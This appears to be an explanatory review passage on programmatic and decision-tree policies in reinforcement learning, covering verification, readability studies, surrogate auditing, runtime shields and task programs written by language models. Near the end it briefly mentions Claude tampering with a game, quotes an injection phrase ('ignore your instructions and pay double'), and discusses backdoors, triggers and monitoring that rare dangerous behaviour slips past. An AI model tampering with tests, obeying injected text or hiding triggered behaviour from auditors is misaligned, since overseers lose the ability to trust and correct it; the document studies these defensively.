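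In 2019, Verma and colleagues proved a similar smoothness property for a PROPEL program. If engine speed changes by a total of less than 0.003, the program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.63. Z3, a tool that checks whether logical formulas can be true, finished the proof in 0.49 seconds.

These results limit the controller's commands but don't cover how the car responds, so they don't show that the car stays on the track. A program that always accelerates gently and never steers would satisfy all of them and leave the road at the first bend. The proof of the steering limit even assumes that the car is on the track, since it requires a position between −1 and 1, which are the track's edges in TORCS.

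Proving that the car stays on the road would require equations for how the car moves and a map of the track. It would also require finding a set of safe situations that the car never leaves under the program's control. Proofs of this kind exist for much simpler settings. The 2018 VIPER paper proves that one of its decision trees never loses a toy version of Pong, whose rules are easy to write down in full.

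Programs were easier to verify than networks in these experiments. The 2018 driving network had three layers of 600 units each, and Verma and colleagues note that Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, had only been tested on networks up to 300 units wide. But verification time is an unreliable measure of readability. Kohler and colleagues point out that trees and networks need very different verification software, so a difference in time may come from the software.

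All of these proofs also assume that the inputs are correct. If the engine-speed sensor fails and returns no reading, the assumption that the reading lies between 0 and 1 no longer holds. Programs that work from images have to find objects first. For the shooting game VizDoom, Weng's agent wrote a detector that finds a medical kit by looking for connected bright areas on the screen. A reader of the code can see that another bright object might fool it. It is hard to tell what might fool a neural detector, but Weng doubts that an agent could solve general image recognition in plain Python without one.

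### Testing readability on people

Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and supported their claim of readability by printing programs. Others have since tested readability on people.

In the largest of these studies, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees (2021)*, 231 online participants used explanations of a policy written as a decision tree, a program or text. Trees helped people predict the agent's decisions more accurately. Participants rated the program significantly harder to use than the tree or the text.

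People with little computing experience predicted about 2.2 points better from a revised version of the text than from the tree, and about 1.4 points better than from the program. More experience shifted people towards trees and programs. The results for inexperienced readers matter less for safety reviewers, who would normally be able to program, and more if the people affected by a policy are supposed to check it themselves.

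Smaller studies give weaker evidence. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people predicted a CartPole policy's actions in five situations, with the policy shown as a tree, a list of rules and a small network. The network had no activation functions, so it only computed weighted sums of its inputs and was far simpler than the networks people usually worry about.

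*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 19 AI experts on which of four kinds of Pong policy they found most interpretable. The experts were told they didn't have to read the policies carefully, so their answers show which policies look readable to experts. An expert could pick a policy as the most interpretable without being able to predict any of its moves.

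*ReShap* (2026) describes a more direct test. Fifty people saw situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and had to predict which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time over four trials, then asked participants how much they trusted the tree. Because everyone used the same tree, the test can't show whether another kind of policy would have been easier to predict.

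In these tests, people predict single actions or give an opinion. A safety reviewer has the harder job of finding a dangerous rule without knowing where it applies. A more informative study would hide a fault in some of the policies and count how many people found it.

### Using a language model as the reader

User studies cost a lot, so Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replaced the human reader with GPT-4. Their LINT score works like this:

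1. One copy of the model reads a program and explains it in plain English.
2. A second copy checks that the explanation doesn't use programming jargon. If it does, the first copy tries again.
3. A third copy sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program.
4. The researchers compare how the two programs behave. They allow five attempts at rebuilding and keep the best result.

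For a set of $n$ programs, the score is the average similarity $B$ between each program $\pi_i$ and its rebuilt version $\pi_i'$:

$$\text{LINT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(\pi_i, \pi_i')$$

LINT was tested on 20 synthesized and 10 human-written programs for MicroRTS. Useless code was added to make the programs harder to read without changing what they did. Each synthesized program got 10 or 23 extra lines, and each human-written one got 38 or 71. LINT scores fell strongly as more useless code was added.

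One way to measure similarity is to count how often the two programs choose the same action. This can be misleading in MicroRTS, because workers spend so much of the game gathering resources that two quite different strategies may produce the same actions most of the time. Bashir and colleagues therefore also compared the programs' match results against ten opponents and the numbers of units they built. Comparing whole matches comes closer to testing whether an explanation lets someone predict what happens in an episode.

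The experiment shows that LINT detects padding, which is useful because the Flappy Bird controller contains idle tests. It is weaker evidence that LINT can rank two ordinary programs by how well people would understand them. Bashir and colleagues warn that the model may have more information about strategy games than the intended reader, or less about an unusual programming language. They also advise against training a system to maximise the score, because the model might then produce explanations that no person could follow.

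Kohler and colleagues use two simpler measures. They estimate the effort of predicting an action from the time needed to compute it, and the effort of reading the whole policy from its size in bytes. A policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A full decision tree ten levels deep has 1,024 leaves, but choosing an action takes only ten tests. The Ant controller, by contrast, has fairly short planning code but runs a long calculation for every action.

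For a fair comparison, they first rewrite every policy as a plain sequence of operations, because a single line such as `policy.predict(state)` could otherwise stand for a whole network. Large and small policies of the same type got almost identical scores without this step. After the rewriting, the measures supported conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, for example that trees are easier to understand than formulas and networks. But measuring time and size can't reveal a misleading name or a comment that contradicts the code.

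### Return against size

If stronger policies had to be less readable, return should rise with program size. Kohler and colleagues have the broadest evidence on this. They distilled neural teachers into about 40,000 small policies of 15 types and sizes, including weighted sums, trees and small networks. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for MuJoCo and 400 for Atari games with objects as inputs.

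More readable policies did not always get lower returns, and sometimes got higher ones. Small networks tended to do best on the simple control tasks and trees on Atari, but no type of policy gave the best balance of return and readability on every task. On MuJoCo and Atari, the small policies got lower returns on average than the teachers they imitated. Some of that loss may come from imitation, since Qiu and Zhu's programs did much better on HalfCheetah when they learned from reward instead.

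The Ant log in *Learning Beyond Gradients* lists what the agent added to a single program and the return after each change. It doesn't record the program's length.

| Latest version | Return | Can a reader calculate the action without a simulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm for four legs | 2,292 | yes |
| Steering corrections | 2,858 | yes |
| Better-shaped rhythm | 3,162 | yes |
| Planning 6 steps ahead with 32 candidates | 3,636 | no |
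| Planning 8 steps ahead with 48 candidates | 3,965 | no |
| Retuned planner that reuses its previous plan | 5,165 | no |
| Faster gait and larger corrections | 5,759 | no |
| Rhythm that adapts to speed | 6,146 | no |

The returns of 3,636 and 6,146 are each from a single episode. The agent first tried a broad search over the rhythm's constants, but that didn't reliably raise the return. More than three quarters of the improvement over the first version came after the agent added planning, which made exact actions impractical to predict by hand.

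Qiu and Zhu's if-then-else program reached a return of 5,680 on Ant without planning, but it has hundreds of weights, so its actions are also hard to predict by eye. A short program that does as well may exist but not have been found yet. On Ms. Pac-Man, the decision tree that *ReShap* gave its participants was easier to read than the PPO network and also scored higher.

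## Programs as tools for auditing a neural agent

Replacing the network with a program would lose a lot of return on HalfCheetah and in many Atari games. A developer can instead let the network keep acting and audit it by studying a program that imitates it. The program's lower return then does no harm, but the audit is less reliable where the program's actions differ from the network's.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

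VIPER, one of the methods in the TORCS lap-time comparison, fits a decision tree to a neural policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed it to produce trees that would replace the network, but the same trees can serve as surrogates. The method has five steps:

1. The network plays some episodes, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
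2. The algorithm labels every recorded state with the action the network chooses there.
3. It gives each state a weight, which is larger where a wrong action would cost more reward.
4. It draws a training set from the recorded states in proportion to their weights, and fits a decision tree to it.
5. The tree plays the next episodes. The states it reaches join the data, with the network's actions as labels, and the algorithm returns to step 3. At the end it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

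The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward if the network acts from $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward if the agent first takes action $a$ and the network acts after that. Suppose that in Pong, with the ball far away, the best action leads to 10 points and the worst to 9.9. The weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst action loses a point, so the weight is 1 and the state is ten times as likely to enter the training set.

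Weighting keeps VIPER's trees smaller because they don't have to copy choices that hardly matter. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score of 21, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. On CartPole, a tree with a single test scored the maximum of 200. On HalfCheetah, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, a return gap of 4%, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

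A person can trace which tests led a decision tree to a particular action. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that people can't do a deep tree's calculations themselves. Some trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

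The weights also have a drawback for auditors, because they measure importance by reward. If a delivery robot earns the same reward for bumping into people as for swerving around them, the states where it has to choose between the two get little weight, and the tree may not reproduce the bumping. An auditor would rather weight states by possible harm, but would first have to decide what counts as harm.

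### A fault in the tree that the network didn't have

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. Both the tree and its neural teacher had perfect scores in testing, but the verification tool found a case where the tree could lose. If the ball starts close to the screen's edge, the paddle can jitter back and forth and let it past.

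Adding one test to the top of the tree fixed this, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the tool proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The neural teacher didn't have this fault, though Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether it has others. An auditor who studied the original tree would therefore have reported a fault that the network doesn't have, and the proof about the repaired tree doesn't show that the network never misses.

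The proof would also hold for the network if someone proved that the tree and the network choose the same action in every relevant state. But that requires verifying the network, the hard problem the tree was meant to avoid. In the full version of Pong, checking how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action took under 3 seconds per state. For a network with the same seven inputs, a similar check took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

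### What 99% agreement is worth

Suppose a surrogate chooses the same action as the network 99% of the time, and treat the disagreements as independent. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the expected number of disagreements is 10, and the chance of none is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or 0.004%. Higher fidelity helps a lot:

| Fidelity per step | Expected disagreements in 1,000 steps | Chance of none |
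|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Real disagreements probably cluster in certain situations. Many episodes could then have none and a few could have dozens, with the same average.

How much a disagreement matters depends on what the auditor uses the surrogate for. If the network is acting and the surrogate only predicts its next action, a wrong prediction doesn't affect the rest of the episode. If the auditor runs the surrogate in a simulator to forecast a whole episode, the errors can build up. For this reason, NDPS also collected data from its programs' own laps in TORCS.

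Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on the damage. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the imitator disagrees with its teacher at a rate $\epsilon$ in the states that the *teacher* reaches, then

$$C(\text{imitator}) \le C(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

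The $T^2$ appears because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and each mistake can raise the cost of up to $T$ steps. With 1,000 steps and 99% fidelity, the bound is useless because it allows an extra cost of 10,000, while no episode can cost more than 1,000.

Ross and colleagues cite an example of a large loss, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The program is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous prediction instead, an error carries forward until a second error cancels it, and their formula gives about 475 mistakes in 1,000 predictions.

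The bound improves if $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in states that the *imitator* reaches:

$$C(\text{imitator}) \le C(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can recover quickly enough that $u$ is 2, the extra cost is at most 20. VIPER's fifth step comes from DAgger, the algorithm by Ross and colleagues that achieves this better bound, although the theory doesn't strictly cover decision trees.

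These bounds limit how much worse an imitator performs. They don't tell an auditor whether it acts for the same reasons as the network, or even whether it chooses similar actions. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which return and fidelity come apart completely. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor. The network walks left and turns off just before the end, where it collects the largest reward. With a corridor of about 100 steps in each direction, two simple imitators do this:

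| Policy | Steps at which it agrees with the network | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 300 |
| Always go left | 99 of 100 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 100 | just under 300 |

The program "always go right" would be an excellent replacement for the network because its return gap is tiny, but it would be worthless as a surrogate because it describes an agent that walks in the opposite direction. "Always go left" describes the network fairly well, although it omits the turn, which is the most important thing the network does, and it would be a terrible replacement.

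### Behaviour missing from the sample

A surrogate can only copy behaviour that appears in its training data. Suppose the network does something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 states, and the auditor collects 50,000 states at random. The chance that none of them shows the behaviour is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.61$$

If a surrogate program matches an agent on every decision except the one in 100,000 where the agent does something dangerous, its fidelity is 99.999%. An agent that makes a million decisions a day would still do the dangerous thing about ten times a day.

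Perfect agreement on the sample doesn't rule this out. If the surrogate matches the network in all of 50,000 new random states, the auditor can be 95% confident only that they disagree in fewer than about 6 of every 100,000 states. The auditor would need about 300,000 states for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, and the fitting algorithm may treat a single example as noise.

These figures assume independent samples. States from the same episode tend to resemble each other, so 50,000 states from 50 long episodes are more likely to miss a rare situation than 50,000 independent states. If the behaviour depends on an input that never occurs in testing, such as a particular code word, no amount of ordinary play will reveal it.

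### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates at all for high-stakes decisions. Rudin's examples come mostly from medicine and criminal justice, but the argument applies to agents too. A surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. If it is wrong 10% of the time and nobody knows when, people can't trust the explanation, so they can't trust the model it explains. They must also debug two models instead of one.

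Rudin also warns that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while relying on different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data.

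The same thing can happen with the Pong networks that rely on the opponent's position, because the opponent follows the ball. A surrogate that uses the ball's position instead could agree with such a network in nearly every ordinary game, and an auditor who read it would miss the network's main weakness. VIPER's Pong tree is particularly prone to this because it receives seven numbers while its teacher receives images. If the teacher relies on something those numbers leave out, the tree can't show it.

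Rudin instead proposes deploying a readable model from the start. She finds that on structured data with meaningful inputs, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. For example, a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs over 130 inputs. This argument is good wherever the return gap is small, but it is less persuasive for HalfCheetah, where the best if-then-else program earns 26% less return than the network.

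Several philosophers have replied that an explanation can be false in places and still be useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that scientists often build deliberate distortions into their models, and tries to separate legitimate simplifications from deceptive explanations. *Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that a successful surrogate is an idealised representation of the network that helps people understand its decisions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that people must know where and how the explanation departs from the truth.

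That condition is hard to meet here, because an auditor with a 99% faithful surrogate knows how often it is wrong but usually not where. A physicist who ignores friction, by contrast, knows what is missing and can estimate its effect. The replies therefore support using a surrogate to understand how a network normally plays, but they give little support for using one to rule out a rare dangerous action.

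An auditor can still use the surrogate as a source of hypotheses and test them on the network. If the Pong surrogate follows the ball, the auditor can move only the opponent's paddle and see whether the network's action changes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) gives explanations a similar role in science, where they can suggest hypotheses about the world that need outside evidence. The auditor's job is easier in one respect, because the auditor can run as many experiments on the network as they want.

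### Recovering a program from inside the network

Rudin's worry about inputs arises because methods like VIPER look only at what the network does. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, also use its internal states. Their method, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next:

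1. Find the smallest network that does the task with 100% accuracy.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Record the hidden states and group them into clusters. Each cluster becomes one state of a *finite state machine*, a table that gives the next state and the output for every input.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the table, and put them into a Python loop.

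For a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. MIPS then wrote a program equivalent to this:

```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits a, b, lowest first:
    output = 1 if a + b + carry is odd, else 0
    carry  = 1 if a + b + carry is more than 1, else 0
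```

This is how people add by hand. The researchers also proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones longer than those in the tests.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples alone. MIPS fails when noise blurs the clusters, or when the network stores information as a continuous quantity instead of in separate states. For instance, it failed to recover a program for finding the most common number in a list. The benchmark also excluded tasks the networks hadn't learned perfectly, and no task in it needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers. The method is fairly convincing for reading very small networks, but it can't yet be used to read an agent.

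Hubinger's 2020 overview of safety proposals describes a much more ambitious use of the same idea, *microscope AI*, which he credits to the researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a network to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then make decisions themselves with that knowledge, without ever letting the network act. They would also use the tools during training to check that the network wasn't pursuing goals of its own.

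If an auditor overlooks a dangerous rule in a network that acts, the network may carry it out. Microscope AI removes this risk because the network doesn't act, although people could still act on a mistaken account of what it knows. Hubinger notes that this approach sacrifices performance, because many people want AI systems that do the work themselves.

### Programs fitted to language models

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) fit programs to the *attention heads* of language models. A head determines how much the model draws on each word of the text when it processes a given word. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's attention pattern, and Claude wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text alone. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

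They measured the match by the overlap between the real attention weights $A$ and the predicted ones $\hat{A}$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum \min(A, \hat{A})}{\sum \max(A, \hat{A})}$$

Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first word and 20% on the previous word, while the program puts 100% on the first word. The overlap is $0.8 / (1 + 0.2)$, or 67%, even though the program puts none on the previous word.

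With the best program for each head, the average overlap on simple stories was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head, partly because many of the heads attend mostly to the first word.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs' predictions. Doing this for a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16% on average. Using programs of the wrong type for at most a tenth of the heads raised it by more than 1,000%, so the models do depend on the patterns. But in TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them, so some of the best-matched programs probably describe heads that do very little. The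 programs also predict only which words a head attends to, while the network still determines what information the head passes on.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changed the model to get exact agreement on a much narrower task, deciding whether a piece of text needs a single or a double closing quotation mark. In a tiny model, Somani replaced attention heads with short programs and retrained the rest. The model regained its performance by routing information around the programs, so anyone reading them would have been studying parts that no longer mattered.

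For a model the size of GPT-2, Somani froze everything except the parameters that depend on the program. The rebuilt circuit gave the same answer as a reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and the full set of proofs took 67 seconds. The proofs cover this circuit on those prompts, not the original model. On a similar task with brackets, exact agreement needed all 144 attention heads, far too many for a short explanation.

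Other researchers fit programs to the decisions of language-model agents, but mainly to save computation. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) replaces individual calls to a language model with Python functions. A function can decline to answer and leave the case to the language model, and the method keeps only functions that rarely give wrong answers on new cases. The ability to decline would be useful in a surrogate, because the program would mark some of the situations it doesn't cover. *Program Distillation* (2026) turns decisions guided by a language model into complete programs, which averaged a normalised score of 0.728 on 27 control tasks and beat PPO. As in the corridor example, that score measures how well the programs perform and doesn't measure how often they choose what the language model would have chosen.

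### Checking each action before it happens

A surrogate program could also monitor a network as it runs and raise an alarm whenever the network's action differs from the program's prediction. This would catch rare behaviour missing from the surrogate's training data. But at 99% fidelity, the surrogate would raise about ten alarms in every 1,000 steps, nearly all of them false.

A *shield* avoids this problem because it doesn't have to predict the network. It is a program that takes over whenever the network's proposed action could lead to danger. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, combine the two in a system called REVEL:

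```
if every possible result of the network's action is in the safe region:
    take the network's action
else:
    take the shield's action
```

The safe region is a set of states from which the shield can provably avoid danger. For example, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from speed $v$, so it is in the safe region if the stationary obstacle ahead is at least that far away. Suppose the car is travelling at 10.2 metres per second with 10.99 metres to go, and the network's chosen action is to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car would have 9.96 metres left and need 10.82 to stop, so the shield brakes instead. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car has 9.99 metres left and needs 9.41.

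The shield's safety proof covers the deployed agent itself, because every action passes the shield's check. The proof holds whether the network proposes a dangerous action in half of all states or in 1 of 100,000. A surrogate can't provide this guarantee even at 99.999% fidelity. However, a shield doesn't explain the network, and it prevents only the dangers that someone has specified.

A very cautious shield interferes more than it needs to, so REVEL improves the shield during training. It starts with a safe, hand-written shield, trains a network behind it, and then fits a new shield that imitates the combined agent as closely as it can while remaining provably safe. This is PROPEL's loop with a safety proof added to each round. The theoretical bound is PROPEL's plus a term that grows with how often the shield intervenes, because the network learns nothing useful from those steps.

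The safety guarantee lowered performance very little in most of the tests. REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on 7 of 10 control tasks and did only slightly worse on 2. It did better than a fixed shield on 4. DDPG and CPO, a method designed for safer learning, violated the safety rules during training on 8 of the 10 tasks. In a car-racing task, DDPG averaged 4,956 violations per run and CPO averaged 22.

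REVEL needs more computation instead. On most tasks, updating the shield took an average of 87% of the training time. In the worst case, the updates took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. On two tasks with simple safety rules, they took less than two minutes.

Anderson and colleagues also had to write a worst-case model of each environment by hand, and the guarantee depends on that model. If the road is wet and the car in the example can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 13 metres to stop from 10.2 metres per second. The shield, which was built for dry-road braking, would let it travel at that speed with only 11 metres left to stop.

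## Whether programs could stand in for more capable agents

REVEL's shield works because an engineer can write down how a car brakes. Much of the work that people want from capable agents is harder to write down. Suppose a shop wants an agent to deal with emails about refunds. The shop has no simulator, no agreed score and no list of everything a customer might write. A program could have one of three jobs here:

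- In *full replacement*, a program reads the emails and does everything, with no network involved.
- A *task program* handles one well-defined part of the job, such as claims that arrive on a form. A language model writes it, and the shop deploys only the program.
- In a *hybrid agent*, a network reads the emails or suggests actions, and a program makes the final decision.

The programmatic policies in the earlier sections control simulated cars, robots and fluids, or play games, and none does open-ended computer work like this. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* comes closest, using Python functions for individual decisions inside an agent that otherwise relies on a language model. The case for each design therefore rests mostly on argument and on evidence from much narrower tasks.

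### A program that does the whole job

Rudin gives a reason to try full replacement. She calls it a myth that an interpretable model must be less accurate, and describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from data that included free-text repair tickets and cable records from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The researchers improved performance much more by reading a model, spotting errors in the data or in their own assumptions, and fitting it again. This process produced their most accurate predictors, which were simple models.

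However, Rudin's claim is mainly about data whose inputs already mean something to a person, and in the grid project people helped turn messy records into such inputs. A program that replaced the shop's whole agent would have to do this for every new email without their help. Rudin also acknowledges a "formidable computational hurdle" in finding good interpretable models, even when the inputs are meaningful.

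In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect that verified code could replace a powerful network with no loss of performance. They argue that networks learn well because small changes to the weights show which way to improve, but that this advantage ends with training, after which ordinary software could carry out the same algorithm just as efficiently. In their plan, AI discovers the algorithm and writes both the code and a proof that the code is safe. People control what the proof has to show, and AI doesn't write the program that checks it.

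Copying a capable agent's network into a Python program is trivial, since the network is already a short piece of code plus billions of numbers. The copy would earn the same return but be just as hard to read. The difficult part is finding a program with enough structure for people or verification tools to work with. So far this has succeeded only on a very small scale, as with the networks that MIPS turned into programs.

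Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that an AI able to turn all of its own knowledge into code might need to be an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work). Some researchers think that would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's network and extract the code, which is MIPS's approach on a vastly larger scale.

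### How much the program would have to know

On the forum LessWrong, critics of deep learning often call its models "giant inscrutable matrices" and hope for something easier to read. The post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that such an alternative is unlikely to exist, because most of the difficulty comes from the knowledge a model has to contain. Its main example is text prediction. Any model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 has to represent a great deal of what people write about, so it would be hard to understand whatever it was built from. This is hard to test, since no other kind of model predicts text that well.

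Byrnes (2025) argues in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* that if programmers put facts about the world directly into an AI's source code, the code would become so long that it was "basically inscrutable", simply because the world is complicated. Along with "tyres are usually black", for example, they would need to cover the tyres that aren't black and the black ones that are muddy.

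A little arithmetic supports this. A program of 200 lines with 40 characters each holds at most

$$200 \times 40 \times 8 = 64{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

so it can store the answers to at most 64,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, even if it contains nothing else. Pong needs very few such answers because the ball follows the same rules everywhere. Breadth-first search solves mazes of any size for the same reason. Customers' emails involve thousands of products, delivery problems and ways of describing them, and many of these facts don't follow from a general rule.

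A designer could move the facts into a database and keep the program short. People could then check the facts one at a time, which is an improvement on a network. But the program would still have to select the relevant facts when someone writes that "the winter ones came and they're no good on my car". To predict what the agent would do, a reader would need to know both the decision rule and which facts the agent had looked up.

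### What the history of AI suggests

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues from history against building human knowledge into AI. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all tried this, and it helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use much more computing power did better. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that people should build in only the methods that let an agent discover things for itself.

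Sutton's argument counts heavily against hand-written sketches and small languages. Without its sketch, NDPS found no working driver in TORCS, so it depended on the kind of knowledge that Sutton expects to become a limitation. The argument counts much less against program search in general, because Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. Coding agents use both, so they may well find better programs as computing power grows, but Sutton gives no reason to expect those programs to be short.

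The failure of older rule-based systems also has more than one possible explanation. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* treats it as evidence that general intelligence probably needs huge numbers of simple connected units, like neurons. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng instead attributes it to maintenance, because repairing rules that broke one another took more work than people could sustain. Coding agents make these repairs much easier, so rules that were once too laborious to maintain may now be worth keeping.

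If Weng is right, the old failures are weak evidence about how well programs could perform in future. They still matter for readability, because people would have to read the rules even if an agent maintained them. One person carefully reading 200 lines an hour, six hours a day, 250 days a year, would take about 33 years to read ten million lines.

### Proving that the whole agent is safe

People wouldn't have to read the entire program if they could prove it safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three things that a guarantee needs:

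1. A *world model* predicts what the agent's actions will do.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* shows that the agent meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on how likely it is to fail.

They list replacing networks with verified software as one option, but their framework doesn't require it. The guarantee can cover an agent that nobody understands, so they are arguing for verification, and for readable programs only where these are easier to verify.

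*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. He expects any design with such a proof to need an impossible amount of computing power, and points out that the proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. REVEL's proof works however complicated the network is, because a simple shield checks every action. This is a counterexample to a stronger claim the paper also quotes, that nobody can prove anything interesting about extremely complex systems.

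The world model is a more serious difficulty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and an agent provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in that model, then Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the agent will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

For a program playing Pong in the simulator, $\epsilon$ can be zero, since the simulator's own code is the world model. If a model of the shop and its customers is wrong once in 1,000 steps, the guarantee over 1,000 steps falls to 37%. A guarantee of 99% would require a model that is wrong only about once in 100,000 steps. The agent may do better than the guarantee, because many errors in the model won't lead to harm.

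Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, so it must be possible to predict the world fairly accurately. This argument shows that good predictions are possible, but not that people could check the model that makes them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of human behaviour may be hard to interpret, and suggest listing everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the agent is safe in every case.

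Some properties can be specified precisely. For example, a program can be made to obey the rule "never refund more than the customer paid" whatever the customer writes. "Give helpful advice" and "don't cause harm" are much harder to specify because nobody has a precise definition of either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such specifications get harder to write as an agent's work becomes more open-ended. A rough substitute, such as counting complaints, may stop tracking harm once a capable agent tries to reduce complaints. Programs therefore seem unlikely to fully replace more capable agents in open-ended jobs, although parts of those jobs may be simple enough for a program.

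### Having a model write a program for each task

A task program only has to deal with one of those parts. For refund claims on a form, a language model might write this:

```
if the order number is unknown: send the claim to a person
if the warehouse has logged the return
   and the claim is no more than the price paid: pay it
otherwise: send the claim to a person
```

The language model may encode a lot about tyres, winter and angry customers, but each program includes only the few facts that its task requires, which answers most of Byrnes's objection.

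A program can also do better than a language model that chooses each action itself. In *Code to Control*, a language model that chose every move in Flappy Bird used 44.5 million tokens and scored 5. Writing a program took 96,000 tokens, and the program survived until the time limit. In Pong, the program scored +18 and the language model choosing each move scored −17. The program took 11.4 microseconds to choose an action, while the language model took 1.29 seconds, about 113,000 times as long.

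Those savings would give developers a commercial reason to use task programs, so the alignment tax could be negative for tasks where a program works. But the difference in skill may not carry over to office work. Flappy Bird requires fast reactions, which language models lack, while reading an email is one of the things they do best.

A task program has other safety advantages. It behaves the same way until someone changes it, so the shop can test the exact version it deploys. The refund program also has no input where a sentence such as "ignore your instructions and pay double" could have any effect, whereas a language model that reads customers' emails might obey it.

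### Trusting the author of the code

People can read the refund program but not the network that wrote it. The shop now has to trust that network and the people who review its code, instead of trusting a neural policy to make every decision.

Each line of the refund program is sensible, but the program never checks whether the shop has already paid the refund, so a customer who submits the same form ten times gets ten refunds. Checking the lines that are there is much easier than noticing that one is missing. A reader also can't tell from the code whether its author left the check out by mistake or on purpose.

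Even so, code is easier to review than a network. Reviewers can search it, test it line by line, compare it with an earlier version and prove things about it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a backdoor planted in a network could be extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger. In a short program, the trigger has to appear in the text or in the data the program reads. For instance, when Claude found ways to tamper with Gallego's game, the tampering was visible in the code.

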